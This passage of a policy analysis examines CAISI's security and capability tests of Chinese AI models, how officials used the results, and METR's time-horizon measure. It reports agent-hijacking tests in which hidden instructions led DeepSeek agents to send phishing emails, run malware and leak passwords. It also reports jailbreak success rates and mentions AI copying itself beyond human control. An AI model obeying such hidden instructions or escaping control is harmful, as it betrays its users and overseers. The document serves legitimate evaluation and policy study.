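The order's stated aims are also broad. It directs officials to help government agencies obtain covered frontier models for cyber defence, so using the models is a declared purpose. Its opening section includes a promise to deploy the best technology "to confront any and all threats to our country". If the NSA used a borrowed model to break into a foreign network, the developer might be appalled, but officials could plausibly answer that the order never limited the model to testing.

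## CAISI's tests of Chinese models and the policies they were used to support

The June 2026 order relies on American companies to hand over their models for testing, but CAISI can test most Chinese models without asking because their developers publish the weights. Between September 2025 and September 2026, CAISI published six assessments of Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, and a member of Congress used it to promote a bill against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In June 2026 White House officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports, but three more on Chinese models followed.

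### How the mandate changed

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its best-known public tests were of American models. In late 2024 it published joint pre-release tests with its British counterpart, starting with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025, and at first it was unclear how much he meant to change. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement largely kept the institute's responsibilities. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for an advocacy group, described the result as a continuation of the institute's core mission. NIST (2025) called CAISI the industry's primary point of contact in the government for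 testing. Lutnick had promised that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But the tasks he gave CAISI went beyond measurement and included guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and helping ensure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards.

The White House gave CAISI more tasks in its AI Action Plan that July. The plan's text, archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), mentions tests of Chinese models in two places. Near the beginning, under a heading about free speech and American values, it tells CAISI to study how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and "as appropriate, publish" the results. Near the end, it tells CAISI to work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, to look for security flaws, backdoors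 and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and to compare those systems with American ones. The plan also told the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, to organise exports of American AI, so the same department promotes American AI abroad and tests its foreign competitors.

Government testers examined DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release in January 2025, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department. The results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them.

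On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CAISI has since been renamed again and is now officially CAISSI, but its reports on Chinese models came out under the older name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists comparisons with adversaries and dominance of standards among the center's tasks.

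### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results.

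The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. One American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks.

CAISI found larger differences in security. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for a user, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for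 the American models.

DeepSeek's models also echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI measured adoption too, and found that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January.

In a statement released with the results, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Whether this is fair depends on the benchmark. The scores below, in percent, are from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published that December.

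| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 36.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 79.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 77.6 |

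V3.1 trailed far behind GPT-5 in hacking. V3.1, GPT-5 and Opus 4 scored within 1.2 points of each other on the broad knowledge exam, and V3.1 scored higher than Opus 4 in science and much higher in mathematics. The phrase "trailing far behind" fits the comparison with the strongest American model in the Chinese model's weakest subject.

CAISI acknowledged some limits. Its cost comparison paired V3.1 with a smaller American model of similar performance, though the match is only approximate, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI also ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, not through the company's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore describe the models and are of little use for judging the DeepSeek app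 on an official's phone, which can send the official's data to a company in China.

### What the later reports found

CAISI's second report covered Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The model was the most capable from China when it was released in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. When asked political questions in Chinese, it agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, a similar rate to DeepSeek's R1-0528. In English it agreed with 7 percent, and it was barely censored in Spanish or Arabic. Few people had adopted it, with a tenth as many downloads in its first month as R1 had.

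In May 2026 came NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, which placed the model about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI reached this figure with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of varying difficulty. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

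p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400)). If V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time. V4's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

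The single figure weights five subjects equally. V4 scored 97 percent in one mathematics contest, compared with GPT-5.5's 100, but only 32 percent in hacking, compared with 71. CAISI estimated the 32 percent from only some of the tasks. Someone worried about cyberattacks needs the hacking result, which the average partly hides.

DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public. CAISI also reported that V4 was cheaper than the comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, which reversed its finding on cost from seven months earlier.

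The next model was GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. According to NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026. It matched a six-month-old American model overall and a four-month-old one in hacking. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to build working attacks on software when a task did not sound malicious. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though CAISI graded the answers for detail and not for correctness.

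None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. The model also resisted custom attacks better than the other open-weight models, though not as well as closed American ones. The weakness that CAISI had found in DeepSeek's models was evidently not common to all Chinese models.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into attacks. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, whereas the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The other test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about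 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The two institutes concluded from this that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it and gives it a way into the network. They also noted that the simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure that an attack route existed.

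The results are sensitive to the details of testing. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in the July assessment but 24 percent on the Kimi K3 page. The difference is small but more than twice the margin of error in the earlier report. Britain's AISI had also run its own hacking tasks on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which offers some check on CAISI's work.

The sixth report, on GLM-5.3, appeared on 17 September. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, cited that assessment in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with free Chinese models, so a government report that reaches similar conclusions is valuable to it.

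### How officials and others used the reports

Lutnick cited the DeepSeek evaluation as evidence when he warned that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation clearly prompted this warning, which was not binding but is the closest any of the reports came to causing an official act.

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* quotes Representative Darin LaHood, a Republican from Illinois, who hoped CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek would win more support from both parties for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Members of Congress had already proposed the bill, so the evaluation can't have been the reason for it. CAISI's main findings also didn't address the most obvious reason for such a ban, which is that the app might send data to China. Axios also quotes a consultant who took the evaluation as confirmation that "PRC models are easier to subvert",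 although CAISI had tested only three models, all from one company.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* asserts that CAISI has found each new Chinese model to be more aligned with the Chinese Communist Party than the last, in Mandarin, English and other languages. CAISI's published results for Kimi K2 Thinking do not fit this claim, since the model was about as censored as R1-0528 in Chinese and less censored in English.

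NIST announced that CAISI had signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. The agreement is to support the evaluation of AI models during procurement for USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI tools. It draws on CAISI's skill at testing, and the announcement does not connect it with the findings on Chinese models.

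However, the agreement gives CAISI a new kind of influence. American developers have shared their models with it voluntarily, for research and to find flaws. If the same staff advise a large customer on what to buy, a developer may wonder whether disclosing a weakness will later lose it a contract. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but a rule separating the two kinds of work would make it easier for developers to be frank.

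NIST's voluntary standards have become binding through procurement before. SP 800-171, its guidelines for protecting sensitive government information, began as advice and is now a condition of defence contracts. A Just Security article recommends the same path for AI tests, with cloud companies adopting the standards first and federal buyers following. Each step could be sensible, but a company could end up losing its government business over a test that began as guidance.

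The debate about banning Chinese models began before CAISI had published anything about them. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, based on unnamed sources, reported in July 2026 that the Commerce Department had circulated draft rules against Chinese open-source models the previous summer. During 2025 officials also considered three other measures:

- placing Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which restricts American trade with them;
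- issuing a security advisory to discourage American companies from using their models;
- making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches.

Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all of these efforts. The release of Kimi K3 and the departure of some of those colleagues revived the idea. CAISI's reports were part of the background, but the model itself worried people more than any assessment of it. Commercial interests were also involved. One of Axios's sources said that leading AI companies or their allies had proposed a ban on open-source models every three to five months.

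| Policy step | Role of CAISI's reports |
|---|---|
| Lutnick's warning about foreign AI, September 2025 | Prompted the statement and served as its evidence |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Cited in support of an existing bill |
| Agreement on federal procurement | Context only |
| Restrictions that officials considered in 2025 | Context at most, and at least one plan came first |
| Renewed talk of a ban, July 2026 | Context; Kimi K3's release was the trigger |
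| Just Security's proposed hosting rules, August 2026 | Would supply the technical criteria |

Only the last of these, which is still a proposal, would use test results to decide which models companies may use. A reasonable argument for it is that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments, and a court might be more likely to strike it down.

### The instruction to stop publishing

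In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on a Wall Street Journal report citing unnamed sources. The officials, who included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would probably keep testing models internally. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

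Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a 30 June letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and praised CAISI for publicly showing how Chinese models compare with American ones so that businesses could avoid unsafe Chinese products. He supported the NSA's role and wanted the two bodies to work together.

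CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 eight days after Budd's letter and published it on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed. NIST's list of notices shows no assessment of an American model after June. It isn't clear whether the letter had any effect, or whether officials meant the pause to cover Chinese models.

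Secrecy is a fair reason to treat American and Chinese models differently, but a weak reason to withhold every report on American models. Details of an unreleased American model's hacking skills could help an attacker or reveal a company's secrets, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it. However, the report on GLM-5.2 also gives scores for American models, including 57.2 percent on ExploitBench for Mythos Preview, the highest in its table. Mythos was one of the models that had originally worried the officials, yet its score was apparently considered safe to publish.

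In a letter to Lutnick released on 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that CAISI no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the Action Plan had asked for them (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda at all. He also criticised the turnover in CAISI's leadership. The administration had ousted Collin Burns in April after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months.

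The reports support his complaint. CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking covered censorship, but its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not. However, the June instruction probably did not cause the change, because CAISI had already left censorship out of its findings on DeepSeek V4 in May. The earlier leadership changes may have contributed, or CAISI may have prioritized tests of hacking ability as Chinese models improved.

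### Rivalry or an open mandate?

Critics could argue from this record that officials turned a measurement body into a tool of trade rivalry. Since the 2025 renaming, all the full assessments on NIST's list have been of Chinese models, with American models as the standard of comparison. The department that published them also promotes American AI exports. Lutnick presented the first set of results as a national victory, after earlier results on the same company's R1 model went unpublished for months. Officials then restricted what CAISI could publish, and in practice only the reports on Chinese models continued.

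The reports are evidence against the harshest version of this criticism, that CAISI wanted only to promote American products. A body with that aim would be unlikely to report that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper, or that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than expected. CAISI also chose its benchmarks in advance, published the developers' own claims beside its results and described the weaknesses of its tests. The political language is mostly in Lutnick's statement.

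CAISI's defenders can also point out that it followed a published White House instruction to test Chinese models and compare them with American ones. A change made this openly is not function creep by Koops's definition. Budd and Khanna both wanted CAISI to do more of this work.

This defence is more persuasive for the choice of what to test than for the choice of what to publish. The public learned of the June instruction from anonymous sources, and of the unpublished R1 results from a former official more than a year later. Nobody announced that censorship findings would stop appearing. The words "as appropriate" in the Action Plan let officials release or withhold a result without giving a reason, so readers can't tell whether the six published reports are typical of what CAISI has found. If CAISI had tested a Chinese model and found it safer than its American rivals, it would not have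 had to publish the result.

### What the tests show about national security

Lutnick's statement treats DeepSeek's weakness as a danger to the United States, but by 2026 officials were alarmed because Chinese models had become strong. Both fears can be reasonable because they concern different victims. An easily hijacked model endangers those who use it, such as a company that lets it read its email, while a model that is good at hacking puts people at risk whether or not they use it. Banning DeepSeek from government devices might reduce the first risk but would not stop a criminal from downloading GLM-5.3.

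A test's validity therefore has to be judged separately for each claim it is used to support. CAISI's hijacking tests are good evidence for a business deciding whether to let a particular model handle its email. They are less useful for judging Chinese models as a group or next year's version of the same model.

The fairness of the safeguards comparison depends even more on who is using it. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including filters that screen requests, but ran GLM-5.2 from its weights alone. This is fair for judging what an attacker can get, since an attacker can also download the weights and even remove the model's remaining refusals. But a bank that runs GLM-5.2 on its own computers could add filters, so for the bank the comparison exaggerates the gap in safeguards.

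The hacking tests support a limited claim about attacks on weakly defended networks. To argue that Kimi K3 threatens the power grid, an official would need evidence about defended systems and about how much the model adds to the tools attackers already have.

These tests don't address some security claims. CAISI's mandate includes looking for backdoors, but none of its published key findings reports one. Benchmarks also can't show whether a developer works with Chinese intelligence or would have to obey its orders. When the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024, it relied on the fact that the Russian company was subject to Russian law, regardless of how well the product worked. Officials who fear Beijing's control over Moonshot could make the same argument about Kimi K3, and high benchmark scores would not weaken it.

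## METR's time horizon as a risk measure and as an index of progress

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, publishes its best-known measure for anyone to use, whereas CAISI can choose which of its results to release. The measure, called the "time horizon", is the length of task, counted in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR introduced it in March 2025 to help judge when AI might become dangerous. Since then, people have used it to predict when human-level AI will arrive, judge how much work AI can take over and argue about policy. METR has tried to limit misreadings mainly by publishing warnings and corrections, which nobody has to follow.

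### Why METR built the measure

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) justified METR's work by the risk that a sufficiently capable AI might develop weapons on its own or copy itself beyond human control. Many developers had promised to base their safeguards on measured capabilities, but models were saturating each new benchmark faster than the last, and no common scale covered models as different as GPT-2 and o1. The paper proposed human working time as that scale.

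The same paper also forecast economic effects. METR chose a month of work as a milestone because an AI that could handle tasks of that length might write large applications or found companies, and might also threaten society. Forecasting was therefore one of the measure's original purposes, so a forecast based on it is not function creep. Some later users departed from the original purpose less obviously, by using the number without the conditions that METR had attached to it.

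### From test results to a time horizon

The original study used 170 tasks. Sixty-six are short tasks, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, that take a person a few seconds. Another 97, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, take between a minute and about 30 hours. The other seven are machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. METR used more than 800 timed attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, or estimated the length if nobody had succeeded. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and software marked the results.

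METR fits a logistic curve to these results. CAISI's similar curve for DeepSeek V4 worked out each task's difficulty from the models' own successes and failures, whereas METR uses the human time. The probability that a model completes a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

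t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes. For 80 percent, 1/p − 1 is one quarter, so these figures imply that β is close to 1 (59 × ¼ ≈ 15). With β at 1, the curve predicts a 33 percent chance of success on a two-hour task and 11 percent on an eight-hour one. Someone promoting the model could cite the one-hour horizon, while someone deciding whether to depend on it might prefer the 15-minute one.

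A 50 percent success rate is more useful for a warning than for a sales claim, because an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success, while an employer has to find and repair every failure. But retrying helps less than the figure suggests. According to METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and failed every time on another third. The outcome varied between attempts only on the rest.

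### From one hour to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95 percent interval of 171 to 249 days. If that continued, AI would reach month-long software tasks between late 2028 and early 2031.

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. Changing the tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper.

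METR warns in the title of its latest update, published on 20 November 2026, that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents evidence on how far models could speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months.

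The individual estimates have become much less certain. The first three rows below are from January 2026, before METR corrected a mistake that had raised recent models' figures. The last row is the later estimate quoted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | 3.3 |
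| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

METR needs many tasks of around 12 hours and longer to locate a 12-hour horizon. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. With so few long tasks, the estimate for a strong model depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR (2026) recalculated the result for Opus 4.6 as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were better, because they fitted a steeper curve. Faisal reports that human times in the November update are again mostly estimates.

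The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

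The difficulty a model faces also doesn't rise evenly with each equal multiple of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. So a straight line on METR's chart need not mean steady progress in ability.

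### What forecasters add

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used the doubling time of METR's time horizon to revise his expectations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically, and concluded that progress was perhaps 50 percent faster by this metric. Using this rate to predict when AGI will arrive assumes that progress on software tasks carries over to other work, which METR's tests don't establish. In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the measure's main creators reports that horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

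The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also assumes that growth will become faster than exponential. One reasonable argument for this is that an AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so the curve must bend upwards at some point if such an AI is ever built. But the data contain little information about when this would happen. According to the January note, changing one parameter in the group's model moves the forecast arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

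Cotra's forecast was more modest. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too low. A working week is around the top of her range, although the November figure comes from a different set of tasks. Cotra, who now works at METR, was predicting the measure itself and not what it might imply about the economy, so she had to assume only that the trend would continue.

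### What businesses, investors and companies add

*The Task Horizon*, a chart page by the business writer Dror Poleg, states that the length of software work AI "can complete reliably" is growing exponentially. The word "reliably" adds an assumption, because the chart shows a 50 percent success rate, which few customers would call reliable. Poleg correctly explains the rate on the page and warns that the benchmark does not measure every real job, but a reader who remembers only the headline will miss the correction.

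According to METR's January note, some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98 percent or more. On the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 98 percent corresponds to tasks little more than a minute long. That figure is a guess, because METR considers its task set too small to measure such high reliability.

A business that uses the trend to plan years ahead assumes that growth will continue uninterrupted and that its own work resembles METR's tasks. Those tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and automatically scored. None requires working with colleagues, so METR can't tell whether a model with a horizon of months could replace someone on a project of that length.

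In the original study, more than 80 percent of the models' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a Google engineer would have earned for the same task. This figure leaves out the cost of failed runs and the time someone must spend working out which runs failed, so investors who infer a profit margin from it would be assuming that failures cost little.

METR's findings have also been reported alongside financial news. Early in November METR published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, mentions the study together with the fears it set off and Anthropic's recent flotation. Someone worried about AI that improves itself would read this finding as a danger sign, while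 a shareholder might read it as a reason to buy. The shareholder would be assuming that faster research leads to higher profits, which METR did not measure.

OpenAI used METR's tasks to lower expectations. According to Faisal, OpenAI reported in a November blog post that its models do worse on the work its own staff give them than on METR's original tasks. The comparison assumes that OpenAI judged success and estimated human time much as METR did.

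*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tried to quantify this gap. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those for Google's. These ratios are rough because the METR figures were inferred from the models' scores on another index, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. The evidence that METR's horizons are longer is more convincing than the estimates of how much longer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

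### What policy papers add

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer on what METR's chart means for AI policy, describes the chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research on AI's capabilities and risks. The explainer introduces the time horizon as a measure of "the complexity of tasks that an AI model can perform". That wording omits that the tasks are mostly technical, and it equates their complexity with the time a person needs to do them.

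A task's measured length also depends on who is timed doing it. When METR tried the method on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that METR would call one hour long might therefore take an experienced employee 3 to 12 minutes. A labour ministry that used the chart to estimate how many jobs AI could do would have to assume that newcomers and experienced staff work at the same speed.

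When the best horizon was about an hour, Epoch AI raised the simpler difficulty that billions of people were still writing emails, most of which take less than an hour. Some of these people may have been slow to adopt AI, but Epoch AI thought limits in the models' capabilities explained more.

### Training towards a warning signal

The January note points out that developers can train models on any task that can be marked automatically. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Developers train heavily on tasks of this kind, so a model can score higher on METR's tests without having been trained on them. Kwa and colleagues thought such training might explain the faster growth in time horizons since 2024.

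The warning still holds, because a model that has learned to carry out long software tasks can do them whatever the developer's motive. But training on tasks that can be marked probably widens the gap between performance on those tasks and on everything else, which makes the horizon a worse index of general progress.

There is less evidence of training on METR's tasks themselves. About 15 percent of the tasks are public, and METR asks developers not to train on them. Excluding these tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, whereas most models' horizons change by 5 to 10 percent. On one public research task, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of these tasks. METR considered the results legitimate because Opus 4.6 is good at this type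 of problem in general, and it suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

Officials and companies also publicise the results of tests for dangerous skills, as Lutnick did with CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek. OpenAI was disclosing a risk when it reported how far GPT-5.6 Sol had got in attacking two web browsers, but a company looking for a tool to find flaws in its own software could take the same result as a reason to choose the model.

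### METR's warnings and corrections

METR has been unusually open about the weaknesses of its measure. It explains on its results page that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for two hours or do everything a person can do in two hours. In May 2026, on the day it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In its February progress report, METR (2026) had already called the enlarged task set nearly saturated. The organisation states that it publishes only estimates it can stand behind, and the page lists three recent models without an estimate.

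METR also corrected an error of its own in March 2026, when it removed a software penalty that had made the fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. METR explained the error, recalculated the figures and published a list of other assumptions that might matter. It says reasonable alternative curves would lower recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent.

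These warnings have reached specialists more reliably than the wider public. Cotra gave the interval for Opus 4.6 and told readers not to take the estimate literally. The newsletter Understanding AI said the same estimate had done much to create an impression of accelerating progress, and noted that METR's chart showed the interval of 5 to 66 hours only when readers hovered over the dot. Newsroom America and Faisal both attribute a doubling time of about four months to the original chart, but the original study found seven months, and four is close to the revised figure from January 2026.

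A warning on METR's website does not legally bind someone who copies the time horizon figure, whereas a police force that searched Eurodac improperly would be breaking the law. METR has more control over its test materials. It keeps about 85 percent of its tasks private, and its staff check suspicious runs for cheating before they publish a score.

### The case for a measure anyone can use

METR says on its home page that its mission is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. By that standard, wide use of the time horizon is a success, even when some users are careless. Legislators and journalists have few other ways to compare a model from 2019 with one from 2026, and without an independent measure they would depend more on developers' claims.

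Critics reply that a familiar chart can make weak evidence look strong. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to the artificial tasks and the small, biased sample of people, and warns that even experts may accept flawed research if it appears rigorous and fits what they already believe. The objection about the sample is fair, since METR's contractors were mostly graduates of highly ranked universities and few people attempted each task. But METR publishes its data and code, so outsiders can test how much such flaws matter, as ErnestScribbler did. Nobody outside the government can do this for the classified threshold in the June executive order.

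Public criticism of the measure focused on its neat, markable tasks, and METR's November update added some that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff scored the designs and found none good enough to use. They rated the best, by Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who has long doubted that benchmarks predict real-world effects, welcomed the change.

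There are only a few of these tasks, and Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such work is much harder to study, "and especially to quantify". METR can't yet give a doubling time for judgement, so people who want a single number will probably keep quoting the software figure.

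## What AI laws and bills say about the use of evaluation results

METR can only ask people to use its time horizon carefully, but a legislature could forbid some uses of a test result and punish violations. Lawmakers have barely begun to do this for AI. The European Union's AI Act, which is in force, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, both have detailed rules on who may see evaluation results. But neither has a general rule on what officials may do with results they lawfully hold, or penalises an official who uses them for another purpose. California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Washington in the autumn set off a narrower dispute about when the government may use a worrying result to stop a model.

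### Keeping a result secret and limiting its use

Confidentiality stops people from disclosing information they hold, while a use restriction stops them from acting on it for another purpose, even if they never tell anyone.

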